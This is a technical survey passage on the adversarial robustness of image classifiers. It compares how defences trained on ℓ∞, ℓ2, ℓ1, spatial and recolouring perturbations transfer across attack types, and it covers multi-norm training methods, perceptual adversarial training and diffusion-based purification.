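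The thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer probably explain the sharp drop. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained the same architecture and found filters of the form

z = ReLU(α(x − ε)),

in which the threshold ε is the training budget of 0.3 and α is positive. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a brightness of 0. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, the filter still outputs zero, so the rest of the network receives no sign of the change. If the attacker raises it to 0.35 and α is 10, the output is 0.5, and the attacker can do this to hundreds of pixels at once.

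Such a threshold would erase much of a colour photograph, and Mądry and colleagues mention no similarly abrupt drop for CIFAR-10. Robustness on photographs can still fall quickly as perturbations grow. Awad and colleagues' ImageNet networks, trained with ε = 2, had almost no robustness at ε = 5.

### How the norm limits overlap

Budgets in different norms are harder to compare, because the sets overlap only partly. If an attacker changes k of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values equally, with a total ℓ2 length of r, each one moves by 255r/√k brightness levels:

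| ℓ2 length | Values changed | Movement of each value | Inside the ℓ∞ box with ε = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 127.5 levels | No, 16 times too large |
| 1 | 100 | 25.5 levels | No |
| 1 | 1,016 | 8.0 levels | Yes, at the edge |
| 1 | 3,072 | 4.6 levels | Yes |

An ℓ2 change of length 1 leaves the ℓ∞ box if the attacker concentrates it on fewer than about a third of the values, and a change of 8 levels to every value falls outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.

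The largest ℓ∞ box that fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 has ε = 4.6/255, so a network that is robust throughout the ball is also robust to ℓ∞ changes of more than half the usual budget of 8/255. The box with ε = 8/255 contains only the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.031, because a longer change made entirely to one input value would exceed 8/255. Robustness throughout the box therefore guarantees robustness only up to 3% of an ℓ2 budget of 1.

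### One kind of training, four kinds of attack

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 against one kind of attack each and tested them against several:

- The ℓ∞ attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.
- The ℓ2 attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 1, twice the RobustBench budget.
- The spatial attack, StAdv, bends the image by moving its content short distances. Its budget is 0.05 on the attack's own scale, according to Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, who reprint several of the results.
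- The recolouring attack, ReColorAdv, shifts the image's colours. Laidlaw and colleagues used the budget from the paper that introduced it.

| Training | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
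| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

Training on ℓ2 changes protects well against ℓ∞ changes, but training on ℓ∞ changes protects much less well against ℓ2 changes. If each network was trained at the budget used to test it, the overlap between the ℓ2 ball and the ℓ∞ box would explain much of this difference. The ball reaches more than halfway to the edge of the box in every direction, while the box excludes large changes to only a few values. The difference also depends on the chosen budgets. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the largest box inside the ball would have ε = 2.3/255, and the ℓ∞-trained network would face an easier ℓ2 test.

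Spatial changes and pixel noise overlap far less. Suppose a pixel of brightness 50 is next to one of brightness 200, and the attacker shifts the picture by three tenths of a pixel at that point. The darker pixel becomes 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 = 95. This change of 45 levels far exceeds the limit of ε = 8, although the picture looks almost the same. In a patch of even colour, moving the content changes nothing, so a spatial attack can't add the faint patterns that an ℓ∞ attack can. The spatially trained network isn't trained on such patterns and is almost as vulnerable to them as an ordinary network.

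Recolouring is also a different kind of change, yet the ℓ∞-trained network is 54.5% accurate under a recolouring attack, not far below the 65.0% of the network trained on recolouring. This is probably because a mild recolouring is much like an ℓ∞ change, but far more restricted, since all pixels of the same colour must get the same new colour. Training on this restricted set of changes gives little protection against the ℓ∞ attack, under which the recolouring-trained network is only 8.5% accurate.

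Greater robustness to the perturbations used in training can carry over a little to other perturbations. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a network trained with TRADES, a variant of ℓ∞ adversarial training. Its accuracy was 3.5 to 6.1 percentage points higher than the standard ℓ∞-trained network's under all four attacks, but only 9.2% under the spatial attack.

### Rotations, shifts and sparse changes

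Tramèr and Boneh tested a cruder spatial attack, which rotates the picture by up to 30° and shifts it by up to 3 pixels. It tries a complete list of small rotations and shifts instead of following gradients, so gradient masking can't weaken it. The results below follow from the accuracies and averages that they report:

| Dataset and training | ℓ∞ accuracy | Accuracy under rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
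| MNIST, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3 | 91.4% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255 | 71.0% | about 9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts | 0.0% | about 83% |

Each MNIST network is highly robust to the kind of perturbation it was trained on but has no defence against the other. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training improves accuracy under rotations and shifts by only about three percentage points.

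Two studies seem to disagree about how well ℓ∞ training protects against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues found that their ℓ∞-trained network was still quite accurate under PGD attacks with ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.5, which change a digit so much that people might misread it. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same kind of network and also used attacks that need only its predicted labels. At an ℓ2 length of 2, its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

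The threshold filters explain both results. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above the threshold, but an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise eleven black pixels to 0.6. PGD rarely finds these changes because the gradient through the filters is zero below the threshold, so the network's apparent resistance to ℓ2 changes was mostly gradient masking.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained MNIST networks on ℓ2 changes of length up to 2. Label-only attacks confirmed that the networks resisted such changes, but their accuracy was just 0.4% under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.3. This is much lower than the 39.5% of Laidlaw and colleagues' ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network, and the overlap between the changes allowed in training and testing again suggests a reason. An MNIST image has 784 values, so the largest ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 2 has ε ≈ 0.07, less than a quarter of the ε used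 in the test.

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, however. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ1 changes with a budget of 2,000/255. The largest ℓ∞ box within that budget has ε = 0.65/255, yet the network was 53.4% accurate against ℓ∞ changes at ε = 4/255. It withstood both kinds of attack on 53.1% of images, compared with only 16.4% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

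Linear classifiers show how protection against one norm can cost protection against another. Suppose a classifier scores an image by multiplying each of its 3,072 values by a weight and adding up the results. One version puts a weight of 1 on a single value, and another puts a weight of 0.018 on each of them, so that both sets of weights have a Euclidean length of 1. The table gives the largest change in score that an attacker can cause, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values:

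| Attack | All weight on one value | Weight spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| ℓ2, budget 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1, budget 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The classifier should rely on a few values to resist ℓ∞ changes, which can alter many values slightly, but on many values to resist ℓ1 changes, which can alter one value a lot. The ℓ2 attack affects both versions of the classifier equally.

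Tramèr and Boneh prove that this conflict is unavoidable for every classifier, linear or not, on a particular kind of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and otherwise equals −y.
- The weak features x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

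With d = 10,000 and α = 2, for example, η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature gives the correct label 50.8% of the time, but the sign of the sum of the weak features gives it 97.7%. A classifier can therefore do well using either x₀ or the weak features.

The theorem allows an ℓ∞ attacker to change every feature by 2η, here 0.04, and an ℓ1 attacker to make changes with a total size of 2. The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the average of every weak feature but can barely move x₀. The ℓ1 attacker can flip x₀ between −1 and +1, but spreading a total of 2 over 10,000 weak features would move each by only 0.0002. Tramèr and Boneh show that for any classifier,

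½ (error under ℓ∞ attack + error under ℓ1 attack) ≥ ½.

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 does equally well, since it is wrong half of the time.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first has the label +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker lowers each of its weak features by 0.04. Its strong feature is still +1 with probability p₀, but its weak features now have a mean of −0.02. The second has the label −1, and the ℓ1 attacker flips its strong feature, which is then also +1 with probability p₀. Its weak features already have a mean of −0.02. The two attacked inputs therefore follow the same distribution, although their correct labels differ. Any answer is wrong for one of the two labels, so the error rates in these two cases add up to 1. The same is true with the labels exchanged. Averaged over both labels, the error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least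 1, and their mean is at least one half.

The theorem extends to other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. The ℓ2 norm pairs with itself, so the theorem doesn't cover ℓ2 paired with any other norm.

A related theorem covers rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction). The attacker can defeat a classifier that relies on the strong feature by hiding it among the weak ones, but ignoring those positions leaves the classifier vulnerable to ℓ∞ noise. The mean error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N, so the bound is weaker when N is small.

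### Whether the proof applies to photographs

The proof depends on the attacks making inputs so ambiguous that even an ideal classifier can't recover the label. But people still recognise most photographs after the faint noise or small rotations that the usual budgets allow, so some way of classifying photographs must resist both kinds of change on most images.

The budgets also have to be large enough. If the ℓ1 budget were 0.9 instead of 2, the attacker could no longer change the sign of x₀. A classifier that used only this sign would resist both attacks, with an error rate of 1 − p₀.

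Real attacks may also leave traces that the data model lacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black areas at its edges. A program could send pictures with these areas to a network trained on rotations and all others to an ℓ∞-trained network. This would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, but not necessarily the best accuracy against an attacker who combines them or picks the better one for each image.

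Tramèr and Boneh accept that their data are much simpler than photographs and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the simple data. If so, the conflict comes from what the networks learn, and a different training method might avoid it. Networks trained on several kinds of perturbation at once lose some accuracy on each kind, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly.

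### Many sizes and kinds on ImageNet

A test with one budget per attack may reveal more about the budgets than about the networks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore tested 32 attacks of five types, each at six or seven budgets, on ResNet-50 networks. They used 100 ImageNet classes and full-size images of 224 by 224 pixels. Three types were limits on the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and the other two worked differently:

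- The JPEG attack converts the image into the frequency components that JPEG compression uses. It limits the largest change to any component instead of to any pixel.
- The elastic attack assigns every pixel a short displacement, smooths these displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and redraws the image accordingly.

Kang and colleagues trained each network on one type of attack, with a budget drawn at random for each batch between zero and a chosen maximum. They used more attack steps in evaluation than in training, 100 instead of 30 for the elastic attack and 50 instead of 10 for the others.

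They chose the range of budgets by two rules. Training at the smallest budget should leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, and the largest budget should either lower accuracy substantially during adversarial training or confuse people. When they deliberately broke these rules by shortening some of the ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks appeared stronger than they were.

Robustness to elastic changes transferred poorly to other types of attack. Training with an elastic budget of 4 or more generally improved accuracy under elastic attacks of that size but lowered it under every other type. A test at a single small budget would have missed this drop. Kang and colleagues weren't confident that even their longer elastic attack found the worst distortions, so the networks may be less robust to elastic attacks than they measured.

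Training on ℓ2 perturbations worked best overall, with slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training under ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy under all the others. This held across the range of budgets at which ℓ∞ training was useful, so the result doesn't depend on how one matches an ℓ2 budget to an ℓ∞ budget. However, all the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, which makes them weaker than attacks that can target the easiest one.

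Laidlaw and colleagues used the same 100 classes but matched the attack budgets by human judgement. Participants saw an original and an attacked image for one second each, with a quarter-second pause between them, and said whether they were the same. At the budgets in the table below, the attacks were about equally noticeable. PAT, in the last row, is described in the next part.

| Training | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring |
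|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% |

The first two rows largely agree with Kang and colleagues. Training on ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ perturbations lowers accuracy by about 10 points under the ℓ∞ attack and raises it by 18 to 46 points under the ℓ2, JPEG and spatial attacks. Recolouring is an exception, with accuracy falling by 6 points. The ℓ2-trained network is also 6.4 points less accurate on unchanged images. Its training attack may have been stronger, in which case the choice of norm would account for less of the gains.

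### Tests with unforeseen attacks

Attackers can use kinds of change that a defender did not prepare for. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore proposed ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet networks on attacks not used in their training, including four that the researchers designed themselves. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that the usual ℓ∞ tests measured only a narrow part of robustness. Because the benchmark is fixed, its attacks are no longer unforeseen once a defender has trained on them or adjusted a defence to suit them.

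Another way to summarise such tests is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a list. For the five attacks in the previous table, it was 0.5% after ℓ∞ training and 12.3% after ℓ2 training. Union accuracy can be lower than accuracy under any single attack because different attacks can fool the network on different images. Laidlaw and colleagues found only partial overlap between the images vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks and those vulnerable to spatial ones.

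Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is meant to improve union accuracy by replacing the norm limit with a limit on how different two images look. To estimate this difference, the training program runs both images through a neural network, rescales the activations in each layer and computes the Euclidean distance between them. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack. Attacks that were similarly noticeable also had similar distances by this measure, whereas their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances varied widely from one kind of attack to another. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit wide enough to cover every kind of attack would be too large for useful training.

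PAT reached a union accuracy of 32.5% without training on any of the five attacks. Much of the gain came from the spatial attack, under which its accuracy was more than twice that of ℓ2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues also report mean accuracy on unseen attacks, which was 46.4% for PAT and 31.5% for ℓ2 training. Part of that gap arises because the ℓ2 figure includes a perceptual attack that left only 0.5% accuracy, while the PAT figure excludes it because PAT trained on that kind of attack. Averaged over the same five attacks, accuracy was 46.4% for PAT and 39.5% for ℓ2 training.

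The PAT network also had only 2.4% accuracy against that perceptual attack. The attack searches more thoroughly than the faster version used in training, and it measures distance with AlexNet instead of the network itself. The PAT network resists many unfamiliar attacks better than the other networks do, but it is far from robust to every change that people would overlook.

### Removing the change before classification

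A defender can also try to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. Nie and colleagues' DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network needs to be trained on any attack. Nie and colleagues prove that the added noise makes the distributions of attacked and clean images more alike. But too much noise destroys the image's content, so the defender has to choose the amount carefully.

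Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, combined purification with adversarial training. They kept the classifier fixed and trained a purifying network on FGSM images, so that the classifier would label the purified images correctly. Both studies used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the budgets from Laidlaw and colleagues' test:

| Defence | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial |
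|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

These are the highest figures under all three attacks, and DiffPure slightly exceeds the 53.9% spatial accuracy of the network trained on spatial changes. AToP's results give no sign that training on FGSM images limited its protection to ℓ∞ changes. The differences between DiffPure and AToP are too small to matter much, because each study measured robust accuracy on only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points.

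The purification figures are less certain than those for adversarial training because an attacker has to compute gradients through a long, random purification process, and inaccurate gradients would weaken the attack. Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 random runs and developed a way to compute the gradients without storing every step, but its accuracy depends on numerical errors staying small. An earlier purification defence, PixelDefend, looked strong until Uesato and colleagues tested it with a better attack.

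The best amount of noise for DiffPure also depends somewhat on the kind of attack. In tests on another network, it was smallest for ℓ∞ changes, larger for ℓ2 changes and largest for spatial ones, so any single setting is a compromise. Nie and colleagues add that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, which leaves DiffPure unable to defend against colour-related corruptions.

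## Training against several kinds of perturbation at once

A network trained against perturbations inside one ℓ∞ box often fails on perturbations outside it. If the narrowness of the perturbation set causes this, training on a wider set should protect against more kinds of change. In experiments, it does protect against the changes that the wider set includes, but protection against those still left out improves much less.

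### Three ways to combine norms

Suppose a defender wants to resist ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, each with its own budget. The perturbation set is then the union of three sets, and the attacker may use any change that lies in at least one of them. Maini and colleagues compared three training methods:

- AVG runs PGD separately for each norm and trains on all three resulting images, which amounts to averaging their losses.
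- MAX runs the same three searches but trains only on the image with the highest loss.
- Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single search that chooses among the norms at every step.

AVG can leave a network vulnerable to one of the attacks. A network with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 4 under the three attacks has a lower average loss than one with a loss of 1.5 under each, but its highest loss is 4 rather than 1.5. MAX would solve the min-max problem if each PGD run found the worst perturbation within its norm. In practice, each run searches only the region allowed by its own norm, without using the extra room that the other two allow.

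MSD uses that room. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Start with no change, δ₀ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. From the current change, take one ordinary PGD step for each norm.
4. Project each result onto the set for its own norm, which gives three candidates.
5. Compute the loss of each candidate, keep the one with the highest loss, and return to line 2.

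A simple example uses an image with two pixels and two norms, ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The pixels change by v₁ and v₂, and the loss is 4v₁ + v₂ + 50v₁v₂. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, with steps of 0.05. The ℓ1 budget is 0.12, and each step changes one pixel by 0.12.

| Step | ℓ∞ candidate | Loss | ℓ1 candidate | Loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.375 | (0.12, 0) | 0.48 | ℓ1 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.70 | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.48 | ℓ∞ |
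| 3 | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.00 | (0.12, 0) | 0.48 | ℓ∞ |

The change kept at step 1 lies outside the ℓ∞ box and the change kept at step 2 lies outside the ℓ1 set, so a search confined to either set could not have followed this path.

MSD also needs fewer gradients. On CIFAR-10, AVG and MAX computed 140 gradients per image in three separate runs. MSD computed 50, because the three candidates at each step share one gradient. However, it also had to compute the loss of every candidate.

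### Results for each norm and for the union

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in six ways. The perturbation budgets were 0.03 for ℓ∞ (slightly below 8/255), 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. They attacked 1,000 test images with several methods per norm, mostly with ten restarts, and counted an image as robust only if every attack on it failed.

| Training | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
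|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD has three times the union accuracy of ℓ∞ training, and its accuracy is only 2.7 points lower under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.2 points lower on unchanged images. Its union accuracy is one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so almost every image it classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attacks is also classified correctly under the other two kinds. The conflict between norms that Tramèr and Boneh proved for artificial data is mild on photographs at these budgets.

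White-box MI-FGSM, one of the attacks tested, left the ℓ∞-trained network with 52.7% accuracy, compared with 50.3% under Maini and colleagues' own PGD attack, so momentum gave the attacker no advantage against this PGD-trained network.

On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG, which reverses the ranking of the two simpler methods. MAX and AVG were also hard to tune. Only about 10% of the settings tried for MAX gave more than 40% accuracy in a quick test with four attacks, while about 40% of those for MSD gave more than 50%.

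MSD does not work equally well on every network. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) used it to train a simple fully connected MNIST network, which had 19.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD and 1.5% under AutoAttack. Maini and colleagues had used a convolutional network and not tested it with AutoAttack.

### A network that resisted only its own ℓ1 attack

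The ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table looks like a failure even at its own task. Under the attack used in its training, however, it was the most robust of the six:

| ℓ1 attack, budget 12 | ℓ1 only | AVG | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 PGD | 69.1% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 35.5% | 80.7% | 73.9% |
| Pointwise attack | 8.4% | 77.0% | 69.7% |
| All three | 7.9% | 54.0% | 53.0% |

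Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and the pointwise attack uses only the network's predicted labels. Neither needs a gradient, and both stay within the ℓ1 budget, so the perturbation set is the same in every row. Random noise fooled the network far more often than gradient-based attacks did, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. The network had become specialised to the search method used in training, much like the FGSM-trained networks, even though its training attack took 50 steps.

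Multi-step training therefore doesn't rule out gradient masking. Masking may affect an ℓ1 search more because each step changes only a few pixel values, and the gradient can favor the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation. The failure isn't inevitable, since their ℓ1-trained MNIST network kept 70.0% accuracy under all ℓ1 attacks, close to its 74.6% under ℓ1 PGD.

The AVG network was also trained on ℓ1 PGD images, but its accuracy under all ℓ1 attacks was no lower than under ℓ1 PGD alone. Adding ℓ∞ and ℓ2 images to the training apparently removed the gradient masking, perhaps because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 searches can still follow a gradient that misleads the ℓ1 search. On MNIST, the same mixture did not prevent masking. The AVG network was 66.5% accurate under ℓ1 PGD but 45.4% under the pointwise attack, and its first layer contained threshold filters like those of ℓ∞-trained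 networks.

### Changes outside the wider set

MSD did not make networks better at handling image changes in general. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with ordinary blur, noise and compression, the MSD network was 74.2% accurate, compared with 75.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 82.7% for the ℓ2-trained one. A change is easier to handle when it lies between the perturbation sets used in training. When Maini and colleagues left ℓ2 out of MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only two points.

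Wider sets also become expensive once they include changes that are not limited by a norm. Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks together, then added a perceptual attack that none of those networks had seen. PAT, their own method, trained on none of the four:

| Training | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ | Spatial | Union of four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
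| ℓ∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, one at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All four, average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| All four, worst | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

A network trained on the worst of the four attacks was about half as accurate under ℓ∞ attacks as one trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone, and it had almost no protection against the perceptual attack. Training on more attacks still protected mainly against the attacks used in training.

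### A perceptual distance instead of a list

PAT replaces the list with a single limit ε on perceptual distance. Write φ(x) for the rescaled activations of the network that measures this distance. The attacker maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε).

The penalty is zero while the perceptual distance is within ε, and beyond that it grows in proportion to the excess. A full attack searches for a suitable λ and ends by moving the image back inside the limit. PAT skips both steps to save time, so some of its training images lie slightly outside the limit.

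The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one, such as AlexNet. The AlexNet version protected better, with a mean accuracy of 48.5% on unseen attacks, compared with 25.3% for ℓ2 training. Under the spatial attack, it was more accurate than a classifier trained on that attack (64.5% compared with 53.9%). But on unchanged images it was 15 points less accurate than ordinary ℓ∞ training, while the version that used the classifier itself was about 4 points less accurate. PAT takes nearly the same time as ordinary adversarial training and about a quarter of the time needed to train on all four attacks.

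PAT may work for reasons other than its perceptual distance. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) kept a penalty but based it on the ℓ2 length of the change (λ‖δ‖₂) instead of the perceptual distance. This penalty sets no fixed limit, so the attack makes larger changes to images that the network classifies confidently than to those it classifies less confidently. They report that average accuracy on unseen attacks was 5.9 points higher than for earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with similar clean accuracy and a faster attack. This suggests that a defender can resist unfamiliar changes without modeling human vision.

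### Penalties aimed at unseen attacks

A defender can also keep the training attacks and change what the network learns from them. Ibrahim and colleagues used risk extrapolation (REx), a method from research on models that face different data in use than in training. It treats each attack as a separate source of data and minimises

average loss + β · variance of the losses across attacks.

Suppose β is 1. A network with losses of 1 and 3 under two attacks has a mean loss of 2 and a variance of 1, for a REx total of 3. A network with a loss of 2.1 under both attacks has a lower total, 2.1, even though its mean loss is higher. The hope is that a network with no weak spot among the known attacks is less likely to have one against other attacks.

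They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using unchanged images, ℓ∞ PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. The "new norm attacks" below are AutoAttack and stronger settings of PGD and DeepFool, none of which were used in training.

| Training | Unchanged images | New norm attacks | All norm attacks | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD only | 80.8% | 28.9% | 16.9% | 12.1% | 50.5% |
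| Average | 80.0% | 16.9% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 24.5% |
| Average with REx | 76.8% | 27.9% | 23.5% | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 27.4% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 56.0% |
| MSD with REx | 77.4% | 30.3% | 19.6% | 22.7% | 58.2% |

REx greatly improves on averaging but lowers accuracy on unchanged images by 3.2 points. It needs about as much computation as other methods that train on three attacks. On MNIST, accuracy on unchanged digits fell further, from 99.0% to 90.0%.

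On the new norm attacks, the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks does slightly better than the one trained by averaging with REx. REx does better on all norm attacks together largely because these include the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was part of its training but not of the ℓ∞ network's. The spatial and recolouring results are better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks, since neither network trained on anything like them.

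Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, need only one training attack. Their variation regularisation adds a second search, which looks for the two images inside the perturbation set S whose logits h differ most, and penalises that difference:

max_(x′∈S) L(x′) + λ · max_(x′,x″∈S) ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂.

The penalty makes the logits change slowly inside the set S, in the hope that they will also change slowly just beyond it. Dai and colleagues prove that the extra loss on a larger set is at most a constant times the variation of the logits over that larger set. The defender can measure variation only over S, so the argument also depends on variation over the larger set rising and falling with variation over S. They prove that it does for certain linear models. For a ResNet-18, they measured both quantities on hundreds of saved versions and found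 that variation over the larger set was bounded by a linear function of variation over S, with a fairly small slope. But a network's logits can still change slowly inside S and sharply outside it, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

In the CIFAR-10 results below, the last column includes four kinds of attack besides the one used in training: ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, ℓ2 changes of length 1, spatial changes and recolouring.

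| Network and training attack | Penalty | Unchanged images | Training attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | no | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | no | 82.8% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | no | 85.9% | 49.9% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | yes | 72.7% | 49.9% | 14.7% |

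For the ℓ∞-trained networks, the gain of 10 to 14 points comes with a loss of about as many points of accuracy on unchanged images. The second search also slows training.

The penalty combines better with PAT. Adding it at a perceptual budget of 0.5, half the usual size, raised accuracy under the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Most of the gain came from higher accuracy under the spatial attack. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by about 7 points each.

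### Purification and its re-evaluations

Purification, which cleans the image before classification, avoids the choice of a training attack altogether. Nie and colleagues' DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, mixes the attacked image xₐ with random noise z as follows:

x = √a · xₐ + √(1 − a) · z,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise.

Nie and colleagues claim that DiffPure gains up to 36 points over adversarial training on unseen attacks. The 36-point figure matches DiffPure's lead over PAT in the ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10. The lead would be only 23 points over the network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on ℓ2 changes.

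In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim, and separately Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li, attacked DiffPure using more accurate gradients through the purification process. Both teams lowered its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 70% to around 50%, roughly the level of ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training in Laidlaw and colleagues' test. The original ℓ2 and spatial figures relied on the same kind of less accurate gradient as the original ℓ∞ figure, so they are probably too high as well. DiffPure may still protect more evenly across kinds of change than a network trained on one norm, but how much more evenly is uncertain.

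### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to keep the training goals from interfering with each other. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train a separate copy of the network for each goal, for example one for ℓ∞ changes, one for ℓ2 changes and one for unchanged images. The training program keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, after an initial period, regularly resets every copy to that average. The final classifier is the averaged network.

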